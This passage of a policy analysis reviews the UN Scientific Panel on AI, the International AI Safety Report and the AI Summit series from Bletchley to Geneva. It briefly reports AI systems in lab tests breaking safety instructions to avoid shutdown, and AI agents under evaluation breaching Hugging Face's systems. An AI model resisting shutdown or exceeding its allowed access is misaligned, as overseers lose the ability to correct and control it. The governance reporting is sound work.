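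Governments still have some indirect influence. They appoint the members, and Germany, Japan and Spain fund the Panel along with the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026, reports that states wanted the UN to provide only logistics and did not want its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. That office now coordinates the secretariat, although the staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance. The resolution left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas member states write them in the IPCC and IPBES.

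### The vote on the members

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote in August 2025, but the appointments were more contentious. The Secretary-General's list of 40 came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. On 12 February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list, which passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against it. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

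The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* summarises the speeches. The American delegate called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing links to a state-owned bank. China wanted capacity-building to be a core issue. Britain asked the members to publish their rules for using evidence and handling disagreement.

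### The Panel's first report and its critics

The Panel first met in March 2026 and elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Three months later, after more than 60 online meetings, it released its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). In a press release, the Panel promised its first comprehensive report in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

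The report covers seven areas, from economics to child safety. A central finding is that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to regulate AI well but may miss their chance to intervene if they wait for conclusive proof. The Panel found more than 40 types of governance instrument in use but little measurement of whether they work. It also found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that in laboratory tests some systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Because the report is broad, it includes problems that an assessment of advanced AI alone might miss. For example, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

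The Panel lists questions it cannot yet answer, including whether AI will raise productivity across whole economies and how much it increases the risk of deliberately caused pandemics. It does not cover military AI, which the resolution excludes.

Pouget and colleagues had feared that a scientist-led UN report would dilute its account of the risks, but so far this has not happened. Reuters put the gravest of them in its headline, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), and some critics thought the Panel had given them too much space. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complain in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the report covers frontier AI and catastrophe at length but the everyday harms of existing systems much more thinly. They suspect that this reflects the research interests of prominent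 members and want the Panel to explain how it chose its priorities.

More broadly, they criticize the Panel for asking for trust without showing how it works. It named its donors but gave no amounts or conditions, and it did not publish members' interests with the report. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, four members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. Tucker and colleagues also object that the Panel faults developers for assessing their own systems but then relies on benchmark scores from developers or groups close to them. Virginia Dignum's criticism carries some extra weight because she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended the Panel.

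They are less convincing when they say it is unclear whether states filter the text. The resolution gives states no such power, and the Panel says it had full discretion over the content. But the Panel had to document disagreement as well as consensus, and its report mostly presents "broad consensus" without showing where members differed. This makes it harder for a sceptical government to judge how firm the findings are.

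In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects to the Panel's definition of AI, which describes systems that perceive, learn and act but does not mention the people who build them. He fears that policies based on this definition will make it harder to hold developers accountable.

The UN Scientific Panel on AI soon showed that it could also respond to events. On 21 September 2026, it released a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Panel concludes that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people can keep control of more capable agents. This was the kind of quick, technical work on advanced AI that the 2024 paper had reserved for a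 body outside the UN.

### The Safety Report without a permanent home

The Bletchley report continued past its one-year mandate. The full first edition appeared in time for the Paris summit of February 2025, and a second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers. The experts again had full discretion over the content. They also publish "Key Updates" between editions, and released the second in November 2025, so their findings now come out more often than the yearly schedule that Pouget and colleagues proposed.

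The International AI Safety Report has not gained the permanent home they wanted. The UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home". When the 2026 edition appeared, the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, according to the report's press release. The arrangement has worked, but the report depends on one government's willingness to continue.

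The links between the two reports are mostly informal. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, the UN has a nominee among the Safety Report's advisers, and the Panel cites the Safety Report on the evidence dilemma. The UN resolution does not mention the Safety Report. Bengio's role in both makes coordination easy, but it also makes them less independent of each other than two separate institutions would suggest.

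There has been less progress on company data. Britain describes the Safety Report as a synthesis of existing literature, and the resolution limits the Panel to existing research. Neither mandate creates the trusted intermediaries that the 2024 paper proposed. The Panel reports that the institutions able to assess AI independently "remain embryonic", and that most countries lack the expertise to examine the most capable models.

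### Was the UN's choice a mistake?

The best argument for the UN's design is speed. A panel that needed line-by-line approval could not have published a report three months after its first meeting, or a brief on an incident from the same summer. The United States, which opposes the Panel's existence, can ignore the findings, but it cannot delay or change them as any participating government could under a consensus rule.

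The argument against scientific independence is that governments can ignore independent reports. *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists*, an article that appears to be Pouget's, argues that on global issues such independence is "often a recipe for political irrelevance". The Panel is too new to show whether this is right. Its reports go to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments can discuss them but do not have to accept anything in them.

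The UN's choice also weakens the original case for two reports. Pouget and colleagues wanted one report with political backing and another with scientific independence, but scientists now control both. A merger would save scarce experts time, spare governments from comparing two assessments, and bring the Safety Report's work into an international institution. The AI safety institutes could supply the technical depth that the UN lacks. Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* calls for linking the institutes' work with the Panel's, though not for a merger.

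Keeping both reports seems safer for now. The General Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms in the session that opens in September 2027, and the Panel depends on voluntary donations. The Safety Report can also examine advanced AI in detail without having to cover agriculture and education. If the Panel survives the review with secure funding and clearer procedures, the case for merging them will be much stronger.

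Even after a merger, there would be no scientific report on AI that governments have formally accepted. The General Assembly could partly fill this gap, without giving governments a veto, by passing resolutions that acknowledge the Panel's reports after the scientists have finished them. It already does this for UNSCEAR's reports, which adds to their legitimacy.

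## A permanent structure for the AI Summit series

Scientific assessments can give governments a common account of the risks of AI, but someone still has to convene them to act on it. For advanced AI, this has mostly happened through the AI Summit series, which has no founding treaty or permanent staff. Each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. In January 2025, Martinet and his co-authors proposed a structure to keep the series going and focused on its original subject.

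### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The first summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the EU in declaring that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The meeting was small but not confined to rich countries. The signatories included Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria, according to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023). On the second day, a smaller group discussed safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies as participants, but not China.

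South Korea and Britain held the second summit in May 2024, partly online. It produced the most specific promises of the series. Sixteen companies from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit that set risk thresholds beyond which they would not release a model. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU also agreed to develop shared thresholds, such as one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. China attended but did not sign. The leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a separate, shorter text, published in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

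France broadened both the attendance and the agenda. Participants from more than 100 countries came to Paris in February 2025, according to the summit statement in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), and the programme included the future of work, culture and AI's energy use. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that 58 countries, including China and India, signed the statement, but the United States and Britain did not. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, the British defence think tank RUSI complained of a turn to "boosterism".

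By the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, the series had become "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). India opened it to 300,000 people. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the final declaration, while Brookings puts the total at 91. The United States endorsed it this time, as did China, Russia and Iran. The declaration was easy for so many governments to endorse because its text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and in much of it the signatories merely "take note" of new platforms and guidelines for spreading AI.

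The declaration does not mention frontier AI, as the American think tank IAPS points out in *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The companies also made milder commitments than they had in Seoul, promising to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. But IAPS adds that several companies had still not published the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul.

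### Why the memo wanted more structure

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2025) when only the first two summits had taken place, and AIGI posted the memo a week before the Paris summit. Henry de Zoete, one of the four primary authors, had led the British government's preparations for Bletchley, so the memo's praise for the early summits is partly an organiser's judgement of his own work.

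Martinet and his co-authors attribute the summits' early success to focus, regularity and political attention. The summits dealt with the most capable systems, which the G7, the OECD and the UN covered only among other subjects. They were also held often enough for one meeting to set a deadline for the next, as when companies in Seoul promised frameworks by the Paris summit. Heads of government attended, which made ministries and companies take the subject seriously and strengthened the companies' safety teams.

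The summits' informality made much of this possible. Nobody had to negotiate a treaty first, and a president or prime minister had good reason to invest in an event they could shape. But informality also made each summit dependent on its host, and a later host might know less about advanced AI than Britain did or care more about something else. Nobody had the job of checking whether governments and companies had kept their promises.

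Strict rules might solve these problems but also drive away the hosts. Velasco and colleagues consider lasting political will more important than any particular design, and they mostly recommend fairly light structures. The table lists each recommendation with the main alternative they rejected.

| Element | Recommendation | Main alternative | Why they rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | A core focus on advanced AI | A broad agenda, as in Paris | It would draw the series into wider disputes, such as those over social media |
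| Participants | A core group (Track 1) and a wider forum (Track 2) | Universal membership, as at the UN | Agreement would be harder to reach |
| Secretariat | A small semi-permanent team, plus the host's own staff | A fully independent secretariat | It would be expensive, slow to negotiate and less flexible |
| Host | Rotation between regions, with bids decided two years ahead | A fixed rotation between countries | A country's turn might come when it was not ready |
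| Agenda | A multi-year plan by three successive hosts (the troika) and a steering committee | The host decides alone | Subjects would shift from year to year |
| Frequency | A yearly summit with interim technical meetings | A summit every six months | Too little time to prepare and to carry out earlier promises |
| Other bodies | Regular contact with the UN and the network of AI safety institutes | Heavy reliance on the institutes' network | China and others outside the network might feel excluded |

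The Paris summit came too soon to test these proposals, though it showed the drift that worried Martinet and his co-authors. New Delhi was the first summit whose organisers had time to adopt them, but India's choice of subject matter was the opposite of the one proposed.

### Track 1 and Track 2

In Track 1, a core group of governments would negotiate on the safety and governance of advanced AI, and any political declaration would focus on those topics. In Track 2, a larger set of countries would discuss how AI could serve the public interest. The host and the steering committee would choose whom to invite.

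Velasco and colleagues suggest four possible criteria for Track 1: national AI capabilities, jurisdiction over the developers of state-of-the-art systems, a concentration of expert talent, and existing or developing regulation. They name 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the EU, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States. The list adds China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the UAE to the 11 governments from the session on safety testing at Bletchley. China is by far the most important addition, because an agreement on advanced AI without it would leave out one of the two leading powers.

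The memo does not explain how the criteria produce this list. The criteria are joined by "and/or", so a country could apparently qualify through its regulation alone, which would admit many more than 16 countries.

The role of companies is even less clear. The executive summary proposes adding the leading AI laboratories to Track 1, with observer status if only countries can be members. The body of the memo gives them observer status outright, but the final table puts them in the group responsible for "decision-making". Track 1 members would sit on the steering committee and choose the hosts, so companies with full membership would help set the agenda for talks about their own regulation. Two of the 30 authors worked at Google DeepMind, an obvious candidate for a seat. Observer status seems better, because governments would get the companies' technical knowledge without giving them a vote.

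The main objection to Track 1 is that 16 governments would negotiate over a technology that affects almost 200 countries. None of the 16 is in Africa or Latin America. Velasco and colleagues expect critics to call it "a small club of rich countries". They reply that Track 2 would include everyone else, and that poorer countries already take part in decisions on broader AI questions at the UN.

Track 2 addresses only part of this objection. It would give Kenya or Brazil a place in discussions of AI's benefits, but their governments would have no say in talks about preventing an accident with an advanced system, which could harm Kenyans and Brazilians too. Both countries signed the warning about catastrophic harm at Bletchley, so Track 2 would be a demotion for them.

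How much this matters depends on what Track 1 negotiates. If its members agreed to restrain the companies in their own territory, other countries would gain protection while giving up little. But if they agreed on who may buy advanced chips or download powerful models, the countries with the most to lose might not be part of the negotiations.

A core group also might not achieve more. The declarations became vaguer as the number of signatories grew, but the 28 countries at Bletchley agreed on a clear statement about advanced AI, and the hosts of the later summits chose to change the subject. A smaller group would still include the United States, whose delegation leader, Michael Kratsios, told the New Delhi summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. An American refusal would matter at least as much among 16 members as it does among 90. Adding a few rotating seats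 for Africa and Latin America would probably slow Track 1 only slightly and would make it much easier to defend. The memo mentions geographical diversity as a possible criterion, but its suggested list applies it only to a limited extent.

No summit has yet adopted the two tracks. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities for the next summit: the opportunities of AI and its safe and responsible use. These resemble the subjects of the two tracks, but the announcement mentions no core group.

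### Would the hosting rule have allowed Geneva?

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. Under the memo's rule, hosting would rotate between regions. Track 1 countries in the region whose turn it was would submit bids, and all Track 1 members would vote two years ahead, so the vote for the Geneva summit would have taken place by June 2025. If Europe's turn had come after India hosted in 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Britain could have bid, but Switzerland could not, because it is not on the suggested Track 1 list.

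In practice, Switzerland volunteered to host the 2027 summit on 25 June 2025, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025), almost exactly two years in advance. Swissinfo reported that the Swiss president confirmed the plan in New Delhi the following February, which left 16 months. The notice was therefore close to what the memo recommended, but it came about through one country's initiative.

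Excluding Switzerland would have been a mistake by the memo's standards. Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues so that the major AI powers will attend. Switzerland is neutral and Geneva hosts many international organisations, which makes the country a natural choice. Track 1 could have admitted Switzerland when it reviewed its criteria, or accepted a joint bid from Switzerland and the UAE. The UAE is on the list and, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE to host 2028 AI Summit*, will co-chair the Geneva meeting. A simpler rule would let any country bid and leave only the vote to Track 1.

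The rule also leaves African countries unable to bid, because none is on the paper's list, even though the paper gives Africa as an example of a region that might take a turn. So far the hosts have alternated between Europe and Asia without a formal rule: Britain, South Korea, France and India, then Switzerland in 2027 and the UAE in 2028. Japan has also expressed interest. If this pattern continues, Africa and the Americas could wait a long time.

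The hosting proposal has still come closer to being carried out than most of the others. The memo called for the next three hosts to be named within six months. Governments took about a year, but by the end of the New Delhi summit they knew who would host in 2027 and 2028.

### Continuity between summits

According to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, the series still has no central secretariat or coordinating body. In Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum*, a non-profit offered to track the commitments from all four summits, one of the jobs Velasco and colleagues wanted a secretariat to do. An outside group can publish a list of unmet commitments, but it has no authority to put them on the next summit's agenda.

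The Swiss organisers told a workshop in May 2026 that they were considering how to institutionalise the series without duplicating other forums, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026). Participants asked for a public register of commitments, with a named owner and a deadline for each. A register would be cheaper than a secretariat and would be a sensible place to start.

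Successive hosts already work together to some extent. India co-organised the Paris summit before holding its own, and the UAE will do much the same in Geneva. This is close to the memo's troika, but India's experience suggests that such cooperation does not keep the summits on the same subject. In the memo's plan, the steering committee would do that. Track 1 members would set the agenda on advanced AI, and the host would set the one for Track 2. Yet hosts would keep "final authority over their summit's deliverables". A government in India's position could therefore accept the committee's agenda and still leave advanced AI out of the declaration.

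The intervals between summits have also grown, from about six months to nine and then twelve, and Geneva will come 16 months after New Delhi. The memo's yearly schedule included an interim meeting where ministers and technical experts from the core group would review progress and discuss the latest science. Switzerland plans preparatory events instead, open to businesses, researchers and civil society as well as governments. These may improve the summit, but they don't replace regular talks between the governments that oversee the main developers. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN Panel's finding that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, it will double at least twice between New Delhi and Geneva.

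Contact with the UN has been weak too. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) criticises the New Delhi Declaration for omitting both the UN Scientific Panel and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was due to open less than five months later. The researcher Marília Maciel says in Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* that India added many new charters and platforms to an already crowded field. The network of AI safety institutes still meets, but the New Delhi Declaration does not mention it either.

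The Geneva summit offers a better opportunity. The Global Dialogue holds its second session in New York in May 2027, a month before the summit. If the organisers coordinate, they could use the session to prepare for the summit. Otherwise the two meetings will compete for the same ministers' time.

### The 2026 update and the other forums

Martinet returned to the subject with 13 co-authors in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an update subtitled "One Year Later". Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) welcome the growth in participation and the choice of hosts through 2028. They also find that the series still depends on informal arrangements, agendas set by the host and an ad hoc secretariat, which limit its long-term effect on policy. In the abstract, they again argue for two tracks, a more durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and technical meetings.

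The New Delhi declaration dropped advanced AI, as they had feared it might, so they have good grounds for repeating the diagnosis. It is less clear that governments will accept the same remedy the second time. Track 1 would need China's support, but none of the five people from Chinese organisations who signed the original memo signed the update.

The 2025 memo justified the focus on advanced AI by arguing that no other forum was dedicated to the most capable systems. The UN Global Dialogue has not changed that. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 member states, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported several thousand participants from more than 170 countries. Safety was one of four themes, alongside AI's opportunities, the divide between rich and poor countries, and human rights and oversight. According to Tanner and colleagues,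 the Dialogue is mandated to hold only one more session, and the United States sent a White House adviser rather than a minister.

The G7 summit at Évian in June 2026 looked more like Track 1, because leaders discussed AI over lunch with executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies. But China is not in the G7, and the leaders' main AI commitments were about child safety.

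The dialogue between the United States and China may be a more serious rival. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, with a channel for reporting incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the talks are not necessarily about the most capable systems. Still, the two countries have most of the world's AI computing power, and they could settle some questions faster than a group of 16. The other 14 members of Track 1 would then be affected by an agreement they had no part in making, which is the position the memo gives to Kenya and Brazil.

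The memo's claim therefore still holds for forums with more than two countries, but the summit series is no longer the exception. Switzerland could restore the focus in 2027, since it has deliberately left its agenda open to new developments in AI. It could set aside one session for advanced AI, as Britain did on the second day at Bletchley, and this time invite China. This would not require a permanent secretariat or an agreed list of members.
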